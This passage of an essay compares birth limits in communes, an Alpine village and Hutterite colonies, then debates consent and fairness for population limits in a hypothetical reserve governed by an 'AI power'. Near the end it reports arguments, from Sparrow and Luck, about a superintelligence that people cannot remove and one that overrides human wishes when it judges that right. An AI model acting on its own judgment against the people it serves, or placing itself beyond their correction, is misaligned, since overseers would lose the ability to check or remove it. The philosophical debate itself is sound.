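The collapse at Oneida had nothing to do with land or food. People who had joined Noyes as adults had accepted the birth rule along with his religion, whereas their children had only grown up with it. This fits Langenbach and Tausch's laboratory finding that people who inherited a rule gained nothing from others having chosen it. But Oneida also had outside enemies and a failing leader at the time, so the generational change cannot fully explain the collapse.

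### One child for every five adults

Twin Oaks, in rural Virginia, dates from 1967 and has no common religion. Members share their income, work 38.5 hours a week and govern themselves through planners, managers and committees. The community's website lists about 85 adults and 15 children. Members earn money from tofu, seeds and book indexing, and buy much of what they need, so their land does not limit their numbers the way Guigo's valley limited his.

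Joining takes a three-week visit and an interview with a membership team, in which candidates tell their life story and discuss how they handle conflict, according to Dogwood, a Virginia news site. Members must also apply to have a child. According to C.A.L.L. (2013), a magazine about communal living, would-be parents must have been members for two years and have done well at looking after other members' children. They put their request to the whole community through the Child Care team, which decides and has to keep the number of children to one for every five adults. Refusals were rare.

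Rare refusals may mean that the rule is mild, or that people who expect a refusal don't apply. *Twin Oaks Commune*, a press feature, describes a couple who left after failing to get approval to have a child. The woman already had two children from an earlier relationship, and asking for a third had itself caused more conflict than the couple could bear. The community's reason was that every child spreads its resources more thinly and the midwife's bill comes out of common funds. Because the couple could leave and have a child elsewhere, the dispute ended without anyone having to enforce the rule.

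A former member of East Wind, a related commune in Missouri, has described a harsher case, an expulsion after eight years of work for having a child without permission. East Wind has been able to keep to about one child for every ten adults because it could always attract more young adults.

A community that limits children by ratio can exceed its limit simply because adults leave. Twin Oaks allows one child for every five adults, so with 85 adults it may have 17 children, and it has 15. But an undated advertisement from the Foundation for Intentional Community, *Twin Oaks, an established, income-sharing, village-scale community is seeking new members*, lists 70 adults and 15 children, one more child than the ratio would allow. If the rule was the same at the time, Twin Oaks was over its limit, possibly because adults had left rather than because anyone had broken the rule. A committee cannot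 withdraw approval for children who already live there, so the remedy was to recruit adults.

The ratio would also be far too low for a community that relied on births to replace its members. In a steady population where everyone lives to 80, 18 of every 80 people are under 18. That is one child for about 3.4 adults, so 85 adults would need about 25 children. A closed population that stayed at one child for every five adults would shrink by about 0.9% a year and halve in under eighty years. At East Wind's ratio of one to ten, it would halve in about 28 years.

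Twin Oaks limits how many dependants its workers have to support and fills the other places from outside, so it does not really limit its population through births. Its own children may well move on too. In the press feature, one father was pleased with how his two sons had grown up there, but another man had realised he would not find a partner if he stayed.

### Late marriage in Törbel

Everyone in a Swiss Alpine village was born there or had married in. The best-studied of these villages is Törbel, a German-speaking village of about 600 people on a steep slope in the canton of Valais. The anthropologist Robert Netting worked there in the 1970s, traced its families through some three centuries of parish registers, and published the results as *Balancing on an Alp* (1981).

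The villagers of Törbel, Switzerland, regulated land and cattle but not births. In 1483 they signed an agreement that barred outsiders who bought land in the village from using the common pasture and forest. By 1517 they had added a rule that no citizen could send more cows to the summer pasture than he could feed through the winter with his own hay. An elected official fined anyone who sent too many and kept half of the fine. Ostrom stressed that the rule was simple to enforce because a household's hay supply determined its grazing rights.

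The winter rule tied the common land to private land, which was scarce. Sons and daughters inherited equally, so couples usually had to wait for their share before setting up a household. Women tended to marry in their late twenties and men at about thirty. Many people never married, and their land went back to nephews and nieces. Births within marriage were also widely spaced.

Nobody ordered this, whereas on Tikopia a family head could tell a younger son to stay single. But the pressure to stay single was similar, and the commons rules may have strengthened it, since someone without hay had no cows on the alp and was a poor marriage prospect.

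An invented example, with numbers plausible for a village of this kind, shows how much late marriage and celibacy could limit growth. The village has 100 adults, half of them women, and 40 of the women marry at 28 and have a child every two and a half years until 40. That is about five children each, or 200 in all. If a third die young, 133 reach adulthood. Had all 50 women married at 20, they would have had eight children each, and 267 would have grown up. Late marriage and celibacy cut the next generation in half, but it is still a third larger than the last, so one in four of the young adults has to leave to keep the population level.

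Törbel admitted almost no newcomers, but people born there were free to leave. Men from Valais served for centuries as soldiers for foreign rulers, and in the second half of the nineteenth century whole families emigrated to the Americas. Ostrom, summarising Netting, says that considerable emigration, late marriage, celibacy and long gaps between births relieved pressure on the village's land.

All four together did not keep the population stable, and it roughly doubled between the late eighteenth century and the middle of the twentieth. Netting thought the potato caused much of this growth, because it fed more people from the same small fields and better-nourished mothers had children at shorter intervals. If he was right, marriage customs that had held for generations failed to adjust when conditions changed, much as the four-child norm on Tikopia failed once younger sons began to marry.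 Some of the extra people emigrated or, after the Second World War, took jobs in the factories in the valley below.

The commons rules, which governed cows rather than people, lasted about five hundred years, longer than any other arrangement in this comparison that people born into a community have kept up.

### Hutterite colonies that divide

Unlike the other communities in this section, the Hutterites have had no limit on births for most of their history, but they have still kept their colonies small. Joseph Eaton and Albert Mayer's *The Social Biology of Very High Fertility among the Hutterites* (1953) reports that married women who had completed their families by 1950 had borne more than ten children on average. Demographers still use the Hutterite birth rate as a standard for human fertility without deliberate limits. The population grew from 443 in 1880 to 8,542 in 1950, almost entirely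 through births. It grew about 4.3% a year, doubling roughly every 16 years.

This is what one would expect from Hardin's reasoning. A colony feeds, houses and clothes every child from common funds, so a couple's tenth child takes no more from its siblings than from the neighbours' children. Hutterite couples therefore don't have the private reason to limit births that Tikopian and Törbel families had, and their religion forbade contraception.

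Hutterite colonies cope with growth by dividing. When a colony grows towards 130 or 150 people, it has more adults than jobs and starts saving for land. After some years it has bought a second farm and put up the buildings. The members then draw up two lists of families, each with its own minister and balanced by age and skill. Everybody packs, and in many colonies the members draw lots at the last moment to decide which list leaves. No one can be sure of keeping the old place, so everyone has an interest in making the new one good.

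Hutterite colonies have kept to their size limit since the first ones were founded in Dakota in the 1870s, but their total population had no limit. At 4.3% annual growth, the descendants of one colony on 10,000 acres would need about 685,000 acres a century later. Alberta passed its law on Hutterite land in response to this growth.

Hutterite fertility has since dropped by roughly half, mostly through later marriage and contraception. Some researchers connect this with the rising price of land, which slows each colony's division and leaves young men waiting longer for a position. If they are right, the Hutterites began to limit births when sending people out became expensive, which would be good evidence that closed groups can adapt. But families were getting smaller all over North America in the same decades, so the Hutterite decline may need no special explanation.

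### What a reserve would have to do without

| Community | How people belong | Recruits from outside | Exit | The rule and how long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carthusians | By choice | All members | To other houses, though a lay brother's vow let the monks bring him back by force | Cap of 13 monks from the 1120s, later relaxed; living on own income for about 900 years |
| Shakers | By choice, plus children they took in | All members | Easy | Celibacy for about 250 years, and still in force among the last few |
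| Oneida | By choice, later also by birth | Some, carefully chosen | Open | Control of births for about 31 years, until 1879 |
| Twin Oaks | Mostly by choice | Constant | Easy | One child to five adults, in force in 2013; the community dates from 1967 |
| Törbel | By birth | Almost none | Emigration and army service | Commons rules for about 500 years; late marriage for at least two centuries |
| Hutterites | By birth | Very few | To new colonies | No limit on births; colony size for about 150 years |

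None of the six kept its numbers steady for more than a generation or so without moving people in or out. The Carthusians and Twin Oaks replaced members from outside, and the Shakers declined when they could no longer do so. Törbel and the Hutterites sent people away. Oneida came closest to sustaining itself through births alone, but it lasted barely long enough for its first children to grow up. Tikopia is a better candidate for a population that stayed steady without migration, but its people also went to sea in bad years, and after 1956 they relied on settlements elsewhere.

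These cases are weak evidence that a closed community cannot limit its numbers. The groups could send people away, and did, so their records don't show what they would have done otherwise. A village that can send a fourth son to the army, for example, has little reason to avoid having him. Apart from Twin Oaks and the modern Hutterites, the groups also lacked good contraception. The record therefore contains almost no trials of a community that had good contraception and nowhere to send people.

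Even so, a reserve would lose some of these tools. It could not select its residents. Guigo's monks had at least a year to find out whether a lay brother would keep the rule, and the Shakers take five years, but a reserve has to accept everyone born there. It also could not settle a quarrel over a third child by letting the couple go, as Twin Oaks did, because expelling people to another town inside the reserve would not reduce its total population.

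Under Ostrom's nested tiers, each small community would have its own allowance. Movement between communities would give people some way to leave, and the Shakers' transfers show that it can also even out local shortages. But local limits would cap the reserve's total population only if the number of communities were also fixed, and if couples who moved somewhere more lenient to have a third child counted against the allowance of their new community. The Hutterites kept nearly every colony within its proper size, yet their total population rose nineteenfold in seventy years as the number of colonies grew.

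A reserve would need a minimum population as well as a cap, because no outsiders would be waiting to fill empty places. The Tyringham figures suggest tracking the number of young adults who stay and have children, since the total population can look healthy for twenty years after such adults begin to run short.

Guigo removed none of the surplus lay brothers and let deaths bring the number down. This method would still work in a reserve that people cannot leave. Suppose a reserve capped at 10 million people has reached 10.5 million, and people live to 80. It has about 131,000 deaths a year and, at an average of 2 children per couple, about as many births. If the average falls to 1.6, births drop by a fifth and the surplus of half a million disappears in about 19 years. Until then the reserve has to feed more people than it planned for, so it can use this method only if it has set its cap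 well below what the land can support.

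## Who bears a limit, and whose consent makes it legitimate

A couple refused permission to have a child could leave Twin Oaks, but if residents could not leave a reserve, they would have to decide whether anyone had the right to refuse that permission. Supporters of an internal limit usually say that it is legitimate because the community chose it, but this treats three independent claims as one.

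### Self-rule, consent and non-domination

Self-rule means that a people, not outsiders, makes its rules. Consent means that each person who lives under a rule has agreed to it. Non-domination, the central idea of the Irish philosopher Philip Pettit, means that nobody has arbitrary power over anybody else.

*Friendly AI will still be our master* (Sparrow 2023) quotes Pettit's definition of domination, under which one person dominates another to the extent that the first can interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in choices that the other is in a position to make. Power is arbitrary when its holder is free to ignore what the people affected think their interests are. The holder need not ever use it, so a slave whose kind master never gives an order is still dominated. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, republicans from classical Rome to eighteenth-century America thought of freedom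 as having no one stand over you, not even a protective despot. Laws and taxes need not dominate people if they can challenge them with a real chance of success.

Tikopia had self-rule, since its population limits came from its own customs. But a younger son whose father told him to stay single had never agreed to those customs and, as far as anyone recorded, could not appeal. A Carthusian novice, by contrast, consented to a rule he had no part in writing. If an AI power ran a reserve for volunteers only, the first residents would also have consented without having self-rule, and their children would have neither consented nor had self-rule.

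People subject to a birth limit can reasonably ask for a fair share of the burden and a way to contest the rule. Unanimous consent, which hardly any law has, is too much to ask, because a single objector could block the limit and people not yet born cannot agree to it.

### Four ways to raise 200 children

If every child survives, a generation of 100 men and 100 women must raise 200 children to keep the population level. If all 100 couples have two children, they share the burden equally. If only 50 couples marry and have four children each, the total is the same, but 50 men and 50 women are childless.

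Suppose one rule allows each of 100 women to have two children, while another allows only 50 of them to marry and have four each. Both rules produce 200 births. If one birth in a hundred kills the mother, as it might without modern medicine, about two women die under either rule. Under the second rule, though, only the 50 who marry bear that risk, and each faces about a 4% chance of dying instead of 2%. The other 50 face no risk but have no children, and in a society where marriage is the only route to standing, they lose that too.

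Somebody also has to choose the 50 couples. If elders do, they will probably favor couples with rank and land. A lottery would give each couple an even chance, although 100 people would still end up childless. Officials would have to draw couples, because drawing 50 men and 50 women separately would select both partners in only about 25 of the 100 couples and just one partner in about 50.

A lottery does less harm if it hands out only the places that other people don't use. If every couple may have two children and ten couples want none, 20 places are spare. If 40 couples then apply for a third child, each has a 50% chance.

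Under Boulding's tradable licences, money would determine how many children each woman could have. *Population Policy through Tradable Procreation Entitlements* (de la Croix and Gosseries, 2006) quotes at length the full proposal, in which certificates come in units of a tenth of a child and a woman needs ten units for each legal child. In the example, each of 100 women starts with 20 units. If the 20 richest buy 20 units each and the 40 poorest sell ten each, the rich have four children each, the poor one, and the other 40 women two. The total is 200 children, the same as without trading.

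Boulding expected this to even out incomes over time, because the rich would spend their money on large families and the poor would have few children to support. But he thought that if the price went very high, the state would probably have to give grants to the "deserving but impecunious" and use taxes to restrain the less deserving. The state would then be judging who deserved children, which the market was supposed to avoid.

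In a model built by De la Croix and Gosseries, whether the rich or the poor buy licences depends on how tight the limit is. Poorer parents in the model have more children to begin with, because they lose less in wages by looking after them. A tight limit makes licences so expensive that the rich buy them from the poor, as Boulding imagined. Under a loose limit licences are cheap, and the poor, who still want more children than the rich do, buy them from the rich. For example, if every couple receives two licences, and 50 poorer couples average 2.2 children while 50 richer couples average 1.8, the poorer couples have bought ten licences.

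De la Croix and Gosseries expect a real scheme to fall into the range where trade favours the rich, because a gradual reform is easier to pass. They add that other effects could outweigh this. For example, the poor would reduce their family size most and so gain the most working time. But de la Croix and Gosseries measure inequality only by income. Under a tight limit the poor have more money and fewer children, and whether that leaves them better off depends on how much they wanted more children.

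Boulding's certificates could go to women only, since he thought only their fertility mattered. This would give each woman something of her own to use, sell or keep, which a younger sister on Tikopia never had. It would also put the whole burden of compliance on women, and a husband or father could press a woman to sell. The demographer David Heer proposed that a mother who lost a child under 18 should get her units back. Without that amendment, families with more child deaths, who are often poor, would lose both the children and the units used to have them.

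| Rule | Childless people | Effect of rank | Effect of wealth | Effect on women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two children per couple | None | None | Little | Equal childbearing |
| Elders choose 50 couples to have four each | 100 | Decides who marries | Families with land do best | Some bear four children, others lose standing |
| A lottery chooses the 50 couples | 100 | None | None, if winners cannot sell | The same split, but by chance |
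| Tradable licences | None in the example | Little | Decides family size | Each has an asset, and poor women have most reason to sell |

### Minorities within a self-governing group

A self-governing community could adopt any of these rules, including the one under which elders choose who marries. Since the 1990s, political philosophers have argued about what outsiders should do when a self-governing minority treats some of its members badly.

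The Canadian philosopher Will Kymlicka distinguishes between two things a group may want, protection from outsiders (for example, a rule that only members can own its land) and power to restrict its own members (for example, by punishing people who give up its religion). Fagan (2006) explains in *Challenging the Right of Exit 'Remedy'* that Kymlicka thinks liberals have to reject internal restrictions of this kind, because people must be free to question the way of life they grew up in.

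Protection from outsiders matters even where a state respects everyone's individual rights. Kymlicka (1998), in *Human Rights and Ethnocultural Justice*, names three areas in which individual rights do not stop a state from wronging a minority: settlement policy, the boundaries and powers of the minority's territory, and language. An AI power could wrong a reserve in the same way, perhaps by moving a million copied minds into it, without physically harming any resident.

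A birth limit fits neither of Kymlicka's categories well. It restricts members, but for the sake of other members and because the group cannot enlarge its land. Some protections against outsiders restrict members too. In *Culture Constrains*, the legal scholar Janet Halley gives the example of a tribal rule that rewards a woman for marrying inside the tribe and penalises her for marrying outside it, much as the Santa Clara rule did.

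The political philosopher Susan Moller Okin (1998), in *Feminism and Multiculturalism*, agreed with Kymlicka that a group with special rights must not discriminate by sex. But she thought far fewer groups would meet this condition than he supposed, because much unequal treatment of women happens inside the household and does not appear in laws. Her point applies even to the rule of two children per couple. Wives have the abortions if husbands refuse contraception, and a strict limit gives families who want a son a reason to abort girls. In China under the one-child policy, the ratio at birth rose to about 118 boys for every 100 girls.

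Okin also doubted that women's acceptance of such customs proves much. Girls who learn from birth that they count for less may accept a rule because they have never felt entitled to object. Older women often have relatively high status within the group, partly because they obeyed its rules and taught them to their children and grandchildren, so they are less likely than younger women to want change.

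The political theorist Chandran Kukathas (2001), in *Is feminism bad for multiculturalism?*, accepted most of this. He conceded that elites dominate groups and that many families bully their daughters into marriage, but he rejected the remedy. He argued that elites are better placed than weak members to capture any state strong enough to correct a group's elite, and that officials look after their own interests first. His example is Australia, where mostly well-meaning governments took Aboriginal children of mixed descent from their parents and only began to stop in the 1970s.

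Kukathas would therefore give groups no right to survive and states no right to reform them. A group's authority over its members depends on their acquiescence and on their right to leave. He grants that acquiescence gives a custom only minimal legitimacy, but he thinks outsiders who dismiss that acquiescence as conditioning take away what voice these women have.

In *Varied Moral World*, the political theorist Bhikhu Parekh also objected to making group rights wait until a group had reformed itself, partly because nobody can measure inequality between the sexes beyond a certain point. The same problem would arise in a reserve, where an AI power that promised self-government once households were equal enough could put it off forever by raising the standard.

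There are other options besides leaving a group alone and taking it over. Zucker (2022), in *Between Intra-Group Vulnerability and Inter-Group Vulnerability*, argues that the choice is reduced to these two when the state's own part in making some members of a group vulnerable is overlooked. An AI power could unintentionally do the same harm by negotiating only with male elders, or by cutting the endowment so that the limit became harsher for those with the least say. It could also help without taking over, for example by supplying contraception directly to women or refusing to deal with a council with no women.

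### Exit from a place with no outside

According to Fagan, Kukathas holds that individuals have only one fundamental right, the right to leave their community, whether or not the community recognises it. He pictures a free society as an archipelago of communities in a sea of mutual toleration. On Tikopia, however, the actual sea made leaving very dangerous.

The right to leave can be hard to use even in an ordinary country. Fagan argues that some women cannot in practice leave a community that harms them, because it has shaped their identities and their ability to act against it. In *Exit, freedom and gender*, Kukathas (2013) accepts that the right also depends partly on the society a person would enter. *Exit Rights and Entrance Paths* recommends supplementing a narrow right to leave with ways into general society.

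Children born in a closed reserve would have no outside society to move to, so their staying would not show that they consent to its rules. The Scottish philosopher David Hume made a similar argument in 1748, when he mocked the idea that people consent to a government by staying in its territory. He wrote that one might as well claim that a man carried aboard a ship in his sleep consents to the captain's rule by staying on board, when he could leave only by jumping into the ocean and drowning.

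An AI power could try to give residents a way to leave by setting up several reserves with different rules. But if all of them were full, a resident could move only when another reserve had a vacancy, and a woman who left because she wanted a third child would need a reserve with room for the child too. The AI power might also offer people a life outside as uploads. Few would accept that just to escape a two-child rule, and those who did might face a limit on copying themselves.

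If people cannot leave, then on Kukathas's account only their acquiescence makes a birth limit legitimate, which is the part Okin attacked. People who cannot escape a rule need to be able to change it, so Pettit's demand that they be able to contest power matters more in a reserve than in a village they could leave.

### Births that other people never agreed to

Opponents of limits cannot win the argument on consent alone, because unlimited births also impose on people who never agreed to them. Suppose the 200 people in the example share their endowment equally, and 90 couples have two children while ten have six. The next generation numbers 240, and every share is a sixth smaller. The 180 children of the two-child couples each lose as much as the other 60, although neither they nor their parents had any say in how many children the other ten couples had.

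In 1967 about thirty governments declared that decisions about family size must rest with the family alone. Hardin denied this right in *Tragedy of the Commons*, though he admitted that doing so made him as uncomfortable as someone in seventeenth-century Salem who denied that witches existed. His reason was that in a welfare state other people help support every child.

Making each family live on its own fixed share, as on Tikopia, does not solve the problem either, because the children who inherit less did not choose how many children their parents had.

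Whether a shrinking share of power justifies a limit depends on how close people are to hunger. A resident whose share drops by a sixth from 10 kilowatts still has more than 8, and it would be hard to justify forbidding a woman a child she wants in order to prevent that loss. But if growing food takes 1 kilowatt per person, a resident with 1.2 kilowatts who loses a sixth has only enough left for food, and the same loss in the next generation would bring famine. A limit would then prevent a harm at least as bad as the one it causes. However, a community that waits until its case is this strong has little time left for gentle methods.

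### A fair AI and an unfair council

Suppose that an AI power limits every woman in one reserve to two children, without exception. In another reserve, a council of older men decides which half of the couples may marry and favours its own families. A woman whom the council has passed over would probably rather live under the AI, and with good reason, because the AI spreads the burden fairly. The council can claim self-rule, but people outside it have little say.

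Both fail on non-domination, though not equally. Sparrow argues that a government's power is compatible with freedom only if officials must justify it in terms that citizens accept, and if citizens can check it when they are not convinced, in the last resort by overthrowing the government. Nobody could overthrow a superintelligence, so people would live at its mercy however kind it was. Under Pettit's "eyeball test", people are free from domination if they can look each other in the eye without fear or deference. Sparrow expects that people would try to please the AI, as dogs and cats please their owners.

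Sparrow also considers an AI that could never want to act against people's interests. He doubts that anyone could build one, and points out that its fixed idea of people's interests might come to differ from their own.

A council of old men can dominate residents as badly as an AI power can, but its members die, depend on others to grow their food and have grandchildren who disagree with them. The chiefs of Tikopia had no soldiers. Residents could remove a bad council within a generation, whereas an AI power might keep its position indefinitely. This is the main reason to prefer a council, though it does little to help a woman who cannot marry now.

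The philosopher Morgan Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, replies to Sparrow that some domination may be acceptable. Luck argues that, by Sparrow's reasoning, people should also hope that God does not exist, since nobody could remove God from power. Luck then imagines a decadent future humanity that plans to use advanced AI to attack every alien civilisation, and argues that an AI that stepped in to stop it would be better than one that could never act against human wishes. People should therefore want "optimal" freedom, meaning as much freedom as they can have while a well-motivated power can still stop them when that is right. Luck thinks parents rightly have this sort of power over their children.

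Luck is not confident that a friendly AI would be the right kind of power, and even if it were, Luck's argument would do little to justify its limiting births. Luck distinguishes a parent who scolds a child slightly too harshly, whom nobody should stop, from one who burns a child with a cigarette. Having a third child is not an atrocity, so the argument better supports an AI that intervenes against forced sterilisation than one that decides how many children people have.

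Residents could also ask the AI to draft a fair rule, or to audit one they had drafted, and then vote on it. They would get most of the benefit of the AI's abilities and keep the decision themselves, provided that some of them could still check its arithmetic.

### Whether anybody may decide for a couple

Some people think neither an AI nor a council may bind an individual's decision to have children, because pregnancy happens in a woman's body and raising a family is the main purpose of many people's lives. In 1968 a United Nations conference in Tehran proclaimed that parents have a basic right to decide freely and responsibly on the number and spacing of their children.

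The economist Amartya Sen argued that compulsion was less necessary than its supporters believed. Between 1979 and 1991, fertility in the Indian state of Kerala fell from about 3.0 children per woman to 1.8 without compulsion, while China's fell from 2.8 to 2.0 under the one-child policy.

Supporters of a limit can reply that a right to decide how many children to have does not include a right to other people's shares of the endowment. The Tehran wording also describes a right to decide "responsibly", which suggests that parents owe something to others. Fertility fell in Kerala as parents came to want small families, but a reserve might include people who want large ones, as the Hutterites did in 1950.

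A middle position is more convincing than either extreme. People could have an absolute right to refuse abortion and sterilisation but still pay a higher tax for a fourth child. This leaves the decision with the couple and makes them bear some of the cost. But a steep tax can stop a poor family from having the child as surely as a ban would, and barely affect a rich one, so the tax would have to rise with income.

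### Conditions for a limit from within

The first condition for a defensible internal limit is an equal burden. The simplest way to meet it is to give each adult a place for one child, which comes to two per couple and does not penalise people for staying single. A lottery would then distribute unused places. The reserve might thank people who gave up a place, perhaps with extra care in old age, but it would have to keep the reward small, because a large one would tempt mainly the poor and in effect bring back the licence market.

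Women also need a vote, but giving one to all women may not be enough. In a steady population where everybody lives to 80, people aged 18 to 44 make up about 44% of adults, and women of those ages about 22%. Residents who have finished having children could outvote those the limit will restrict. Given Okin's doubts about older women, any tightening of the limit should need a majority among women of childbearing age as well as among all voters.

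The limit has to be carried out humanely, with free contraception for both sexes, a ban on forced procedures, and no penalty that reduces a child's food, schooling or standing as a member. For births over the limit, Heer proposed that the government buy a matching number of licences on the market. A reserve without a market could do the same by offering fewer places in its next lottery. If five couples had an extra child, the next draw would have 15 places instead of 20. This is a little unfair to the next applicants, but it doesn't punish the child.

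Couples who thought officials had treated them unfairly would need a court independent of the council. Otherwise, the council that made the rule would also judge complaints about it, as Justice White described at Santa Clara. In a large reserve divided into many communities, the communities could supply judges to one another, as Italian cities once hired magistrates from elsewhere.

Each generation should also be able to review the limit while its members are young enough to have children. If residents voted every 30 years, a woman who turned 18 just after one vote would be almost 48 at the next. With a vote every ten years, everyone would have had a chance to vote by the age of 28.

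The founders would have to settle in advance what happens if a vote to renew the limit fails. If the limit lapsed at once, a narrow majority in a good year could permanently shrink everybody's shares. If it stayed in force, people would be living under their grandparents' decision with no way out. If it stayed for a few more years while residents negotiated a replacement, and then expired, both sides would at least have a reason to agree.
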